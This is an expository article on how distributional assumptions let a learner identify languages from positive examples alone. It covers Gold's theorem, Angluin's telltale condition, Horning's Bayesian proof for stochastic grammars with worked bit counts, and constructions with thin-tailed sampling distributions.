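# Distributional assumptions that make positive-only data sufficient for learning

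## Why positive examples alone do not determine a language

Learning from positive data means working out what belongs to a set from examples of its members alone. An early form of the problem is grammatical inference, which Horning (1969), in *A Study of Grammatical Inference*, defined as discovering an acceptable grammar for a language from finite samples of it. According to Horning, the linguist Noam Chomsky stated this task formally in 1957. Researchers studied it partly because of how children learn to speak. Shafer (2021), in *Language Identification in the Limit*, points out that children often hear phrases like "don't tickle me" but seldom hear "don't giggle me" with a sign that it is ungrammatical.

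Every string in a language also belongs to any larger language that contains it, so positive examples can show that a guess is too small but not that it is too large. Restricting the candidate languages in advance may be part of the remedy. A statistical remedy is also available if the examples are drawn at random from a probability distribution and the learner knows enough about that distribution. A string's continued absence then becomes evidence that it is not in the language.

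### One sample and several languages

Horning begins with a sample that the computer scientist Jerome Feldman had used in 1967. It consists of ten strings over the letters a and b:

b, bb, aa, baa, aba, baba, abba, bbaba, bbaa, aabb

Feldman inferred a small grammar, a set of rules for rewriting symbols, from these ten strings. S may become b, bS or aA, and A may become a, bA or aS. Starting from S and rewriting until no capital letter remains produces a string of the language. The capital A is present exactly when the number of a's so far is odd, so the grammar generates the nonempty strings with an even number of a's. This set, called EVEN here, contains all ten strings.

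The ten strings also belong to ALL, the set of all non-empty strings of a's and b's, which has a shorter grammar (S becomes a, b, aS or bS). They also belong to the finite set of just these ten strings. Horning comments that a finite sample determines neither a particular grammar nor even a particular language.

More data would help with some of these mistakes. If the true language is ALL and the learner has guessed EVEN, the learner will eventually see a string such as ab, whose odd number of a's refutes the guess. If the true language is EVEN and the learner has guessed ALL, no positive example can refute the guess, because every string in EVEN is also in ALL. ALL is then an overgeneral hypothesis, meaning one that strictly contains the target language. Johnson (2004) gives a linguistic counterpart in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*. A child who had acquired English plus some verb-first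 sentences such as "Kicked Mary the boy" would never hear an English sentence that showed the extra sentences were wrong.

Learning is still possible in this case. A learner who knows that the language is either EVEN or ALL can guess EVEN until a string with an odd number of a's appears, then switch to ALL. This learner eventually settles on the correct language in either case. The same method works for any finite list of candidates if the learner always guesses one that fits the data and contains no other candidate that fits. Learning can become impossible only when there are infinitely many candidates, though each can be very simple.

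### Gold's theorem

E. Mark Gold formalized the problem in a 1967 paper. He defined a language as a set of strings, though the definition extends to any set of permitted items. A text for a language is an infinite sequence, in any order, that contains every string in the language at least once and no other strings. A learner is any function that takes the examples seen so far and returns a guess. It identifies the language in the limit if, after finitely many wrong guesses, it settles permanently on a correct one. It need not detect when this has happened. To identify a class of languages, a single learner must succeed on every text for every language in the class.

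This standard is lenient, since the learner may be wrong a million times first, and some infinite classes of languages can be learned under it. Shafer's lecture notes give two examples. A learner can identify the class of all finite languages by always guessing the set of strings seen so far, because every string in a finite language will have appeared after some point. A learner can also identify the class of sets that contain every natural number except one, by guessing that the missing number is the smallest one not yet seen.

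Gold's theorem states that no learner can identify a class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite language. The argument is easiest to follow with numbers in place of strings, using the sets {0}, {0, 1}, {0, 1, 2} and so on, together with the set of all natural numbers. If a learner can identify each of these finite sets, an adversary who knows how the learner behaves can build a text on which it fails.

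The adversary presents 0 again and again. An endless run of 0s is a text for {0}, so the learner must at some point guess {0}. As soon as it does, the adversary switches to presenting 1 again and again. The 0s already on the record, followed by 1s for ever, would be a text for {0, 1}, so the learner must at some point guess {0, 1}. At that moment the adversary switches to 2. The sequence looks like this, with the length of each run depending on the learner:

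0, 0, …, 0, 1, 1, …, 1, 2, 2, …, 2, 3, …

This sequence contains every natural number, so it is a text for the set of all natural numbers. On this text, the learner guesses {0}, then {0, 1}, then {0, 1, 2}, and keeps returning to wrong guesses forever, so it fails to identify the infinite set.

The learner cannot avoid failure by guessing "all natural numbers" early. If it makes that guess while the adversary is repeating 2 and never changes it, the adversary keeps repeating 2 forever. The sequence is then a text for {0, 1, 2}, and the learner has settled on an overgeneral hypothesis.

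The sets {0, …, n} are only some of the finite sets of numbers, but adding the others does not make learning easier, because a learner that identifies a larger class must also identify every language in the smaller one. The argument also works for any infinite language, since one can number its strings and use "string number n" in place of n. For EVEN, the adversary would reveal the strings one at a time, and the learner could never safely generalise from the strings shown so far to the rule about even numbers of a's. Johnson proves a more general result: no learner can identify a class that contains an endlessly growing chain of languages together with the union of the chain. Horning reports one consequence, that a learner cannot identify even the finite-state languages from text. These are the languages that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise, and EVEN is one of them.

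Much of Johnson's article corrects misreadings of this result. The theorem concerns how the languages in a class contain one another, not how complex each language is. An infinite class in which no two languages share a string is trivially learnable, however intricate the languages are, because one example identifies the language. The theorem also covers all learners, whatever their memory, strategy or bias. Johnson considers, for example, a learner that abandons the larger of two languages if 1,000 sentences go by without one that only the larger language contains. This is a sensible way to treat absence as evidence, but it fails if the text can be arbitrary, because an adversary can withhold such a sentence until number 1,001.

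The proof depends on the adversary's freedom to choose the order of the text. Each string in the language must appear eventually, but there is no deadline, so the adversary withholds each new number until the learner has guessed a language that excludes it. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari (2025), in *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit*, apply the same tactic to a class with no finite languages, which consists of the set of all integers and every set that lacks exactly one integer. The adversary lists the integers but skips one. When the learner guesses that this integer is missing from the language, the adversary supplies it and begins to skip another. Every integer eventually appears, so the language is the set of all integers, but the learner wrongly guesses infinitely often that one is missing.

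Restricting the order of examples can help the learner a great deal. Horning reports that Gold considered texts in which a primitive recursive function (a simple kind of computation that always halts) determines the string at each step. A learner can identify more classes of languages from these texts than from any of the presentations with negative examples that Gold studied.

Dana Angluin's 1980 condition, which Shafer presents with a proof, identifies exactly the classes of languages that can be learned from every text. Each language L in the class must have a finite subset, called its telltale, such that no language in the class contains the telltale and is a proper subset of L. A program must also be able to list the telltales. Negative examples remove the obstacle to learning, because a single string labeled as outside the language can refute an overgeneral guess.

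### Random examples

A less drastic change is to draw the examples at random instead of letting an adversary choose them. A stochastic source draws each example independently from one fixed probability distribution. The support of that distribution is the set of strings with positive probability. Following Angluin (1988), *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) calls a distribution valid if its support is exactly one of the candidate languages. A valid distribution for EVEN therefore gives positive probability, however small, to every string with an even number of a's, and zero probability to any other string, such as ab.

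With a source of this kind, a learner cannot be expected to succeed on every possible sequence. A source for EVEN could produce b forever, and no learner could recover EVEN from that. But if b has probability p, less than one, the probability of n such draws in a row is pⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows. Identification with probability one therefore requires the learner to identify the language in the limit on all random samples except a set whose total probability is zero. Anything learnable before remains learnable, because with probability one a random sequence from a valid distribution contains every string of positive probability, and so is a text.

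Feldman's sample shows what a learner may gain from knowing how strings are produced. If a source for ALL picks a or b with equal probability and stops after each letter with probability one half, then half of the strings of any given length have an even number of a's, and the chance that ten draws in a row all fall in EVEN is 1 in 1,024. A learner who knew that ALL would produce its strings this way would have good reason to doubt ALL after ten such examples, although none of them contradicts it. This inference depends on knowing the source, because another source for ALL might give the strings with an odd number of a's a combined probability of one in a million, and ten draws in EVEN would then be expected.

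Horning proved that a learner can identify stochastic grammars from positive examples. Clark (2001), in *Unsupervised Language Acquisition*, argues more broadly that if an ergodic random process (roughly, one whose long-run frequencies settle down) generates the language, then more or less every class of interest to linguists is identifiable with probability one. But Charikar and colleagues report that if no learner can identify a class from text, then no learner can achieve an error rate that goes to zero from random draws either, if it knows only that the distribution is valid. Claims as broad as Clark's must therefore assume some further knowledge of the distribution.

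### The set, the distribution and the grammar

When strings have probabilities, "learning the language" can mean learning which strings are permitted or learning to predict how often each will occur. Feldman's grammar becomes a stochastic grammar when its options are given probabilities. If each of the three options for S, and each of the three for A, has probability 1/3, then each letter in a string multiplies the string's probability by 1/3. The string b has probability 1/3, aa has 1/9 and aabb has 1/81. If the option that ends the string instead has probability 1/2 and the other two have 1/4 each, the probabilities become 1/2 for b, 1/8 for aa and 1/128 for aabb. The set of strings is still EVEN, but the distribution over it has changed, which matters only to a learner who wants to predict how often each string will occur.

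Even the exact probabilities of all the strings do not determine the grammar. If we add a third symbol, T, with the same options and probabilities as S, and let S become bT where it used to become bS, the new grammar has an extra rule but gives every string the same probability as before. No sample of any size can therefore distinguish the two grammars. Horning calls grammars weakly equivalent if they have the same set of strings, and stochastically equivalent if they also agree on every probability. He adds that demanding the very grammar that produced the data is in general neither possible nor desirable.

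Knowing the distribution exactly is enough to identify the set, because the set is its support, but a close estimate may not be enough. Moving one millionth of the probability from b to ab barely changes the distribution, but its support is then no longer EVEN.

### Demonstrations as positive examples

The same problem arises when a machine learns by watching an expert. The items are then trajectories, the sequences of states and actions that an agent passes through in one run, and the "language" is the set of trajectories that the task permits. Suppose a worker drives a cart through a warehouse fifty times and never crosses a painted strip on the floor. The learner sees fifty permitted trajectories but no run that crosses the strip and is marked as forbidden, because an expert who respects the rule does not break it to demonstrate it. The hypothesis that the cart may go anywhere fits all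 fifty runs and would fit fifty more, just as ALL fits Feldman's ten strings.

Routes add a complication that strings do not have, because an expert chooses a route for being good as well as for being allowed. The worker may therefore have avoided the strip only because the way across it is longer. To infer anything from the absence of crossings, the learner needs an idea of how often this worker would have crossed the strip if it were allowed, and that is an assumption about a distribution over trajectories.

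Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward behind that distribution. The reward is a numerical score for states and actions, and the expert's behaviour tends to make it large. It plays the role that the grammar played for strings, and the data likewise fail to determine it uniquely. Adding the same amount to the total reward of every trajectory leaves the comparisons between trajectories unchanged, so a learner who knew exactly how often the expert takes each trajectory still could not tell the original reward from the shifted one.

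## Horning's proof that stochastic grammars can be learned from positive examples

Several grammars can generate every string in a sample and yet differ in how likely they were to produce the sample. In his 1969 thesis, Horning described a learner that uses this difference to choose between grammars from positive examples alone, and proved that its probability of choosing the wrong one falls towards zero as the sample grows. The proof is consistent with Gold's theorem because it assumes that the examples come from a random source and that the learner has a good deal of information about that source.

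### What the learner knows

Horning assumes that the source is one of a countable class of stochastic grammars, so a learner can list them as G₁, G₂, G₃ and so on. To keep the class countable, he allows only rational numbers as rule probabilities. The learner can compute each grammar's prior probability, which is its probability of being the source before any data arrive. The list must also run roughly from more probable to less probable grammars, in the sense that for any threshold δ the learner can compute a position T(δ) after which every grammar has a prior probability below δ.

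The source draws each string independently from the true grammar's distribution. Horning called this "the really strong condition". He thought it was almost certainly valid for photographs of nuclear events in bubble chambers, which physicists were then encoding as strings, and perhaps a good approximation for speech. He thought it failed completely in some other applications.

Each listed grammar includes the probability of every option in every rule, so at first the learner also knows these probabilities. Finally, the grammars are unambiguous, meaning that each string has only one derivation. The probability of a string is then the product of the probabilities of the options in that derivation. No general method can decide whether a context-free grammar is ambiguous, so Horning's learner rejects only the grammars that give two derivations to some string in the sample.

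The prior could come from what Horning calls a grammar-grammar, a stochastic grammar whose strings are written grammars. A grammar's prior probability is then the probability that the grammar-grammar produces it, and grammars with more or longer rules tend to have lower priors.

After seeing a sample, the learner scores each grammar by multiplying its prior probability by its likelihood, which is the probability that the grammar would produce that sample. By Bayes' theorem, this score is proportional to the grammar's posterior probability, its probability given the sample. The learner chooses the grammar with the highest score. If the priors are correct, no other way of choosing a grammar makes fewer errors on average.

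### The ten strings measured in bits

Horning applies this scoring to Feldman's ten strings and compares the grammars for EVEN and ALL. He measures probabilities in bits, so a probability of 1/2 is one bit, 1/4 is two bits, and so on. Multiplying probabilities then means adding bits, and the best grammar has the lowest total.

| Grammar | Bits for the grammar | Bits for the ten strings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
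| ALL | 15 | 64 | 79 |
| EVEN | 23 | 50.56 | 73.56 |

The number of bits for each grammar comes from a small grammar-grammar with equal probabilities throughout. One bit determines whether the grammar has one rule or two. Each option then takes three bits: one for its letter, one for whether a capital follows the letter, and one for whether the rule has a further option. If a capital follows, one more bit determines which. ALL has four options, two of them with capitals, so it takes 1 + 12 + 2 = 15 bits. EVEN has six options, four of them with capitals, so it takes 1 + 18 + 4 = 23. These totals leave out the capital on the left of each rule, which would add one bit to ALL and two to EVEN.

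The ten strings contain 32 letters, and each letter takes one derivation step. ALL offers four equally likely options at each step, so each letter costs two bits. EVEN offers three, so each letter costs log₂ 3 bits, which Horning rounds to 1.58. By his figures, the difference between the totals makes EVEN about 44 times as probable as ALL. The rounding slightly inflates this ratio; with log₂ 3 at 1.585, EVEN's total is 73.72 bits and the ratio is about 39.

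The prior favours ALL by 8 bits, a factor of 256. The likelihood favours EVEN by a factor of 4/3 per letter, or about 9,955 over 32 letters, and dividing this by 256 gives the ratio of 39. EVEN would have overtaken ALL after 20 letters. Since this source for EVEN produces strings of three letters on average, about seven strings would usually be enough.

ALL does badly here because it must spread its probability over a larger set of strings. Half of that probability goes to strings with an odd number of a's, and their absence from ten draws accounts for the factor of 1,024 found earlier. The remaining factor of nearly ten comes from string length. ALL stops after each letter with probability one half, so its strings average two letters, while those in the sample average 3.2. A good part of the evidence against the overgeneral grammar therefore depends entirely on the rule probabilities that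 the learner takes as known, and not on missing strings.

### Why the score needs both a prior and a likelihood

A learner that used likelihood alone would prefer to EVEN a grammar with a single rule that lists the ten strings as equally likely options. This grammar gives the sample a probability of one in ten billion, or 33.2 bits, against 50.7 bits for EVEN. Horning shows that no distribution can give a sample a higher probability than one that exactly matches the frequencies in it. The learner will therefore always choose a grammar that reproduces the sample and excludes everything else, if the class contains one. Each time a new string appeared, the learner would have to add it to the list, and it would never reach a general rule.

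Such a list has a low prior probability because it is long. Suppose that writing it takes one bit for each letter, one bit after each letter for whether the string continues, and one bit after each string for whether another follows. The list then takes 74 bits, and its total of about 107 is far above EVEN's. Stolcke and Omohundro (1994) use the same balance between prior and likelihood in a later method, described in *Inducing Probabilistic Grammars by Bayesian Model Merging*. Their learner starts from a grammar that copies the sample, which has the highest likelihood but usually a very low prior probability. It then merges symbols for as long as doing so raises the posterior.

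A learner that used the prior alone, always guessing the simplest grammar that fits the sample, would make the opposite error. Only finitely many grammars are simpler than ALL, but ALL contains infinitely many finite languages, so some of these languages have no grammar simpler than ALL. If one of them is the true language, ALL fits every sample from it and comes before any correct grammar in the order of simplicity, so the learner never guesses a correct one. Horning uses this argument to show that a measure of simplicity must depend on both the grammar and the sample.

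How quickly the likelihood outweighs the prior depends on the prior. *Grammatical Complexity and Inference* (Feldman, Gips et al., 1969), which Horning co-wrote, compared the same two grammars under a different grammar-grammar. This one assigned 12 bits to ALL and 28 to EVEN, so EVEN had the lower total only for samples of at least 39 letters. Under that prior, Feldman's ten strings would still have favoured ALL, by a factor of between six and seven.

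The likelihood term must also keep growing with the sample. Feldman and colleagues tried a measure that divided the number of bits needed to encode the sample by the sample's length. Under this measure, the fit term for ALL never exceeds two bits, however many strings arrive. They argued informally that if the target language contained every string of a's and b's except aaaaaaaa, a learner using the measure would choose ALL forever, because any correct grammar must be more complex.

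Horning's score can correct this error because the evidence accumulates, though very slowly. ALL gives aaaaaaaa a probability of 1 in 65,536. If the true source omits that string and keeps the other strings in the same proportions, each example adds about 0.000022 bits against ALL. If the correct grammar took 50 more bits to write than ALL, the learner would need around 2.3 million examples to make up the difference.

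### The enumerative procedure

The class contains infinitely many grammars, so the learner cannot score them all. Horning's procedure finds the one with the highest score after examining only finitely many. For a sample of k strings, the learner takes four steps:

1. Go through the list until reaching the first grammar that can generate every string in the sample.
2. Compute this grammar's score, its prior multiplied by its likelihood, and call the result δ.
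3. Compute T(δ), the place in the list after which every prior is below δ.
4. Score every grammar from the one found in step 1 up to place T(δ), and guess the one with the highest score.

Step 1 always ends, because the true grammar is in the list and can generate the sample. The learner can safely stop at T(δ). A likelihood is a probability and cannot exceed one, so a grammar's score cannot exceed its prior, and every grammar beyond T(δ) has a prior below a score the learner has already found. Grammars before the one found in step 1 have scores of zero, because each cannot generate at least one string in the sample.

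Suppose ALL is the first grammar in the list that generates the ten strings. Its score is 2⁻⁷⁹, so the search would have to include every grammar of up to 79 bits. Horning shortens the search by using the limit on likelihood. No grammar can encode these ten strings in fewer than 33.2 bits, so a grammar of more than about 46 bits cannot score higher than ALL. Once the learner has scored EVEN, it can lower this cutoff to about 40 bits. These changes do not affect the guess.

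The prior therefore penalizes complicated grammars and lets the learner determine when to stop searching. Horning points out that without a prior, the learner could never be certain that it was safe to stop. If nobody has supplied one, the learner can assign prior probabilities almost arbitrarily, for example by halving the probability at each place in the list. As long as the true grammar has a positive prior probability, a poor choice of prior can delay learning but not prevent it. But the guarantee that no other rule errs less often at a given sample size requires the prior to be correct.

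### The proof of convergence

Stochastically equivalent grammars have the same likelihood on every sample, so no sample can distinguish them. Horning therefore defines the best grammar as the one with the highest prior among those that match the true source exactly, taking the earliest in the list if there is a tie. The ratios between these grammars' scores never change, so the learner never guesses any of them except the best.

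His Theorem V.7 compares the best grammar with all the others, called rivals here. It states that, for any factor N and any small probability ε, the probability that some rival's score comes within a factor N of the best grammar's score is less than ε for every sufficiently large sample size. The proof below takes N = 1, and so bounds the probability that some rival ties with or beats the best grammar. The same proof works for a larger N if each rival's prior is multiplied by N throughout.

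Let the best grammar have prior w and give string x the probability p(x). Let a rival have prior v and give x the probability q(x). For a sample S of k strings, write p(S) and q(S) for the products of these probabilities over the sample. The ratio of the two scores is

Λ = v q(S) / (w p(S)).

The rival ties or wins when Λ is at least 1. Since Λ is never negative, the probability of this is at most the average of Λ over samples from the true source. For the same reason, it is also at most the average of √Λ. Horning uses the √Λ bound for a finite group of relatively probable rivals and the Λ bound for all the rest.

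Take the probable rivals first. The average of √Λ is √(v/w) multiplied by the sum of √(p(S)q(S)) over all possible samples. Because the draws are independent, this sum equals Rᵏ, where

R = Σ √(p(x)q(x)),

and the sum runs over all strings x. The number R measures how much the two distributions overlap. For any string, √(p(x)q(x)) is at most the average of p(x) and q(x), with equality only if the two are the same. The averages add up to one over all strings, so R is less than one whenever the distributions differ at all. The chance that this rival wins is therefore at most √(v/w) Rᵏ, which shrinks to zero as k grows.

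If EVEN is the source and ALL is the rival, R is about 0.683. ALL's prior is 256 times as large as EVEN's, and the square root of 256 is 16, so the chance that ALL is at least as probable as EVEN after k strings is at most 16 × 0.683ᵏ. This bound is 35 per cent for ten strings and falls below 1 per cent at twenty.

This argument fails for infinitely many rivals at once. Some may have rule probabilities arbitrarily close to the true ones, so their values of R are arbitrarily close to one and no single sample size makes all the bounds small. Every possible sample may also have a rival that lists its strings.

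Horning deals with these remaining rivals through their priors. In the average of Λ, the factor p(S) cancels, leaving v/w times a sum of q(S) over samples. That sum is at most one, so the chance that the rival wins is at most v/w, whatever the sample size. The chance that any rival after place M in the list wins is therefore at most the total prior of those rivals divided by w. Since the priors sum to at most one, the total after place M can be made as small as we like by choosing M large enough.

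For a large enough M, the later rivals have a total prior below εw/2, which keeps their combined chance of winning below ε/2. Only finitely many rivals remain, and the geometric bound applies to each, so their combined chance also falls below ε/2 when the sample is large enough. The probability that the learner guesses wrongly is then less than ε.

### Convergence in probability and with probability one

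The theorem shows that a wrong guess is unlikely at any given large sample size. Identification with probability one is a stronger condition, because it requires the wrong guesses to eventually stop. For example, a learner might make a mistake on its kth guess with probability 1/k, independently of its other guesses. Its chance of a mistake tends to zero, but with probability one it makes infinitely many mistakes.

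Horning acknowledges that a random source can produce "all sorts of perverse information sequences" and shows only that their total probability becomes negligible as the sample grows. His bound for the improbable rival grammars is the same at every sample size, so by itself it does not rule out an endless series of increasingly rare mistakes.

Two standard results in probability theory close this gap under his assumptions. For each of the probable rivals, the bounds √(v/w) Rᵏ have a finite sum over all k, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma the rival wins only finitely often with probability one. For the improbable rivals, Ville's inequality shows that the probability that their combined score ever reaches the best grammar's is at most their total prior divided by w. This is the same quantity as in Horning's proof, but it now covers all sample sizes at once. A suitable choice of M makes it arbitrarily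 small, so Horning's learner identifies the best grammar with probability one.

Unlike Gold's learner, Horning's can also estimate how likely its current guess is to be right. Horning notes that the grammars the learner has not examined can add only a limited amount to the total score, because their remaining prior probability and their likelihood both have known upper bounds. This gives a lower bound on the posterior probability of the current guess, if the prior is correct.

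### Strings that are not independent

Horning remarks that the strings need not be independent as long as each string's relative frequency converges to its probability. He writes that a "virtually identical proof" of his theorem would then apply, but he does not give it. Dropping the independence assumption would be useful in practice because neighbouring sentences in real speech or text influence one another.

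The remark needs a condition on how quickly the frequencies converge. Suppose a source has one rule, which turns S into a or b with probability one half each. Suppose also that a's make up 60 per cent of the first 10,000 strings and 51 per cent of the first 100 million, with the excess over one half shrinking in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the sample size. The frequency of a converges to one half, but after 10,000 strings a grammar with probabilities 3/5 and 2/5 fits the sample better than the true grammar by about 290 bits. After 100 million, a grammar with probabilities 51/100 and 49/100 fits better than the true grammar by nearly 29,000 bits. A grammar can encode these fractions with only a few extra bits, so the learner keeps moving to new fractions and never settles on one half.

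Independent draws avoid this because their frequencies typically differ from the true probability by only about one divided by the square root of the sample size. A fraction chosen to match such a small deviation usually improves the fit by about one bit, which is less than the number of bits needed to write the fraction. In the example with slow convergence, the learner still has the right set of strings and gets ever closer to the right probabilities. It fails only to settle on the exact distribution, as Theorem V.7 would have guaranteed it would.

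### When the rule probabilities are unknown

A learner will seldom know the rule probabilities in advance, and assuming that all the options in a rule are equally likely does not always work. Horning's example, based on a result Ira Pohl published in 1967, is a grammar for arithmetic in which S becomes T or S+T, T becomes P or T\*P, and P becomes a or (S). If all the options are equally likely, each expression contains on average two bracketed expressions directly inside it, each of these contains two more, and the derivation may never end.

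Horning's solution is to list grammars without their probabilities and treat the missing numbers as quantities to learn. Before any data arrive, the learner may regard every possible setting of a rule's probabilities as equally likely. Suppose that the derivations so far have applied a rule F times and taken one of its r options f times. The estimated probability of that option is then

(f + 1) / (F + r),

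which is Laplace's rule of succession. To score a whole sample, the learner charges each derivation step according to the current estimate and then updates the counts. The total does not depend on the order of the strings. It equals the likelihood averaged over all possible settings of the probabilities.

With this method, Feldman's ten strings take 64.45 bits to encode under ALL and 51.33 under EVEN, compared with 64 and 50.72 when the probabilities were fixed. If the grammars still take 15 and 23 bits, EVEN is about 35 times as probable as ALL instead of 39. Not knowing the rule probabilities therefore makes little difference for this sample. ALL remains less probable because no setting of its probabilities can exclude the strings with an odd number of a's as long as both letters remain possible.

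When the rule probabilities are unknown, the learner converges to a grammar that can reproduce the true distribution with the fewest adjustable probabilities. A rule with r options has r − 1 of these, since the probabilities must add up to one. Each adjustable probability adds about half of log₂ k bits to the encoding of a sample of k strings, because larger samples determine it to more decimal places. This addition grows without limit as k increases, so it eventually outweighs any fixed difference in rule length. Horning sketches an argument for this result for samples whose frequencies converge, and says in a footnote that the result surprised him when he first derived it.

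Horning also tested the method on a computer. In a three-minute run, his program INFER received strings of A's with odd lengths and no negative examples. It began with the grammar for all strings of A's, which took 4 bits to write, while the grammar for odd lengths took 9. After seven strings, with lengths 1, 3, 5, 1, 1, 3 and 7, the odd-length grammar had the lowest total in bits and became the program's guess. The program had estimated the rule probabilities from the same seven strings.

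### The cost of enumeration

The procedure has to consider every grammar no more complex than the one it finally guesses, and their number grows exponentially with complexity. Horning estimates that between several hundred and a few thousand finite-state grammars over two letters are no more complex than the grammar EVEN. Only about 20 of them can generate all ten strings in Feldman's sample, but the program still spends time generating and rejecting the rest.

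The number of possible grammars grows rapidly as more capitals are allowed. Suppose that every option is a single letter or a letter followed by a capital, as in EVEN and ALL. With two letters and N capitals, Horning's formula gives 2 to the power 2N(N + 1) possible grammars, which is 4,096 with two capitals, about 17 million with three and about 1.1 trillion with four. Many are useless or differ only in the names of their capitals, but the program must have some way to exclude them.

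Horning reduced the work by building larger grammars out of smaller ones. If a grammar generates the sample, merging two of its nonterminals produces a smaller grammar that also generates it, because every old derivation still works after the renaming. So if a small grammar fails to generate the sample, the program can discard every larger grammar it would make by splitting one of the small grammar's nonterminals in two.

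Even so, the longest run of INFER, which took 45 minutes, did not succeed. Horning wanted it to infer a grammar with three capitals that generates strings of A's with lengths 1, 4, 7 and so on. The program did construct this grammar, but after the first few strings its total was still 3.7 bits higher than that of the grammar for all strings of A's. Horning estimated that about two more strings would have made its total the lower of the two. But the next string set off another round of splitting, which took up the last two thirds of the run.

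Comparing grammars was quick by contrast. A separate program that scored a fixed list of grammars took a few seconds on its largest test. Horning concluded that the main obstacle was the time spent generating and rejecting grammars that do not fit the sample, and that his programs were too slow for all but very small grammars. For a grammar as large as that of the programming language ALGOL 60, he thought that even a better search would not be enough, because too many simpler grammars would also fit and a learner would need a "staggering" sample to prefer the right one. He suggested that a learner might instead infer grammars for parts of the language and then combine them. Later researchers replaced exhaustive enumeration with faster algorithms for more restricted classes.

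## What the learner must know about the sampling distribution

Horning's learner knew how often each grammar would produce each string. At the other extreme, a learner might know only that its examples are independent draws from a valid distribution for one of the candidate languages. Clark and Lappin (2009) remark that assuming a random source is uninformative "on its own", because a stochastic process can model anything.

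A learner that knows only that the sampling distribution is valid can identify no more families of languages than a learner given arbitrary text. It can identify more if it also knows a positive lower bound on the probability of each string, even a crude one.

### Validity alone adds nothing

An indexed family is a list of languages L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, with a program that decides whether any given string belongs to any given language on the list. One example consists of the sets {0}, {0, 1}, {0, 1, 2} and so on, together with the set of all natural numbers. In *Learning of Indexed Language Families from Stochastic Input* (1996), Kapur and Bilardi considered distribution-free learners, which must succeed whatever valid distribution produces the examples. They proved that such a learner can identify an indexed family with probability greater than 1/2 exactly when some learner can identify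 that family from all texts.

Random draws from a valid distribution form a text with probability one, so any family learnable in Gold's sense is also learnable from random draws. More surprisingly, a learner that may fail on nearly half of all samples gains no new families, even though its task seems much easier than Gold's.

Dana Angluin had proved a similar result in her 1988 report *Identifying Languages from Stochastic Examples*. As Kalavasis and colleagues state it, if a countable collection fails her telltale condition, then for every learner there is a valid distribution under which, with probability at least 1/3, the learner never settles permanently on one correct entry in the list.

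### A source with a thin tail

The problem arises, for example, when the possible targets are the finite sets {0, …, k} and the set of all natural numbers. A patient learner counts its draws and keeps track of k, the largest number so far. It guesses {0, …, k} if it has made at least 10ᵏ⁺³ draws, and all natural numbers otherwise. It therefore needs 1,000 draws to guess {0} and 10,000 to guess {0, 1}.

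This learner identifies every finite set with probability one, because the largest number eventually appears and the waiting time then runs out. It also does well on many distributions over the infinite set. For example, if each number k has probability 1/2ᵏ⁺¹, the chance that the first 1,000 draws are all 0 is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and later mistakes are even less likely.

Suppose that the chance of drawing a number above k is 1 in 10ᵏ⁺⁵. The number 0 has probability 0.99999, the number 1 has 0.000009, and each later number is a tenth as probable as the one before. Every number has positive probability, so this source is valid for the infinite set. But the chance that anything other than 0 appears in the first 1,000 draws is at most 1 per cent, so after 1,000 draws the learner almost certainly guesses {0}. After 10,000 draws, the chance that it has seen a number above 1 is at most 1 per cent, so it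 almost certainly guesses {0} or {0, 1}. The same bound holds at every later power of ten, with the cutoff rising by one each time. So with probability at least 99 per cent, the learner guesses a finite set infinitely often.

Waiting longer would not help, because a thinner tail would defeat the longer wait. Nor does the argument depend on the learner having explicit waiting times. Take any learner that identifies every finite set in the family with probability one, and build a source in stages:

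1. Start with a source that always produces 0. At some sample size n₀, the learner must guess {0}.
2. Give the number 1 a probability so small that it is unlikely to appear in the first n₀ draws. The learner will probably still guess {0} at n₀. But the source is now valid for {0, 1}, so at some larger size n₁ the learner guesses {0, 1} with probability close to one.
3. Give the number 2 a probability so small that it is unlikely to appear in the first n₁ draws, find a size n₂ at which the learner probably guesses {0, 1, 2}, and continue in the same way.

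Each new probability should be at most half the one before, so that all the later additions together remain negligible at the earlier sample sizes. In the limit every number has positive probability, so the source is valid for the infinite set. At size nₖ, however, the sample probably contains no number above k and looks just like a sample from {0, …, k}, so the learner guesses that finite set. If the chance of an exception at least halves from each stage to the next, then by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, with probability one, only finitely many exceptions occur and the learner is wrong infinitely often.

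Nobody intervenes once the draws begin, but the small probabilities have the same effect as the delays that Gold's adversary imposes.

The construction also explains the figure of 1/2. Suppose a learner identifies each finite set with some probability p greater than 1/2. The same stages then give a source for the infinite set on which the learner fails with probability at least p, and so succeeds with probability below 1/2. A learner can identify each set in the family with probability exactly 1/2, whatever the distribution, by tossing a fair coin once at the start. If the coin lands heads, the learner always guesses the infinite set, and if it lands tails, the learner always guesses {0, …, k}, where k is the largest number seen so far.

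Assuming that the source's probabilities are computable would not help the learner. If the learner is a program, another program can run it on simulated samples and work out how small each new probability must be, so the resulting distribution is computable. Kalavasis and colleagues also note that Angluin's negative result holds even for distributions that a Turing machine can compute.

### From random draws back to arbitrary text

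A more general argument covers every family at once. According to Charikar and colleagues, Angluin used results by Pitt on learners that toss coins, and connected these learners with learners that see random examples.

Any text for a language defines a distribution that gives the first entry probability 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, adding the probabilities where a string is repeated. This distribution is valid because the text contains every string in the language and no others. A learner that succeeds with probability above 1/2 under every valid distribution must therefore do so on draws from this one.

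A second learner, reading the text in order, can calculate what the first would do. After t entries, it considers every sequence of t draws from the entries it has read and works out what the first learner would guess on each. It then adds up the probabilities of the sequences that lead to each guess and chooses the guess with the largest total. It has to leave out sequences that use later entries of the text, but their combined probability is at most t/2ᵗ, which is already below 1 per cent when t is 10.

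The first learner eventually settles on the correct language with probability above 1/2, so the correct language's total must at some point rise above 1/2 and stay there. From then on the second learner is always right, so it identifies the language from an arbitrary text without using randomness.

Several entries in the list may describe the same language, so the votes for that language may be split among them. Kalavasis and colleagues solve this by replacing each guess with the first entry in the list that agrees with it on the first n strings of some fixed ordering. Once n is large enough, every correct guess is replaced by the same entry.

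### A lower bound on each string's probability

The thin-tailed source succeeds because its designer chooses the probabilities after finding out how long the learner will wait. If the learner knows in advance how small the probabilities could be, it can choose its waiting times to suit them.

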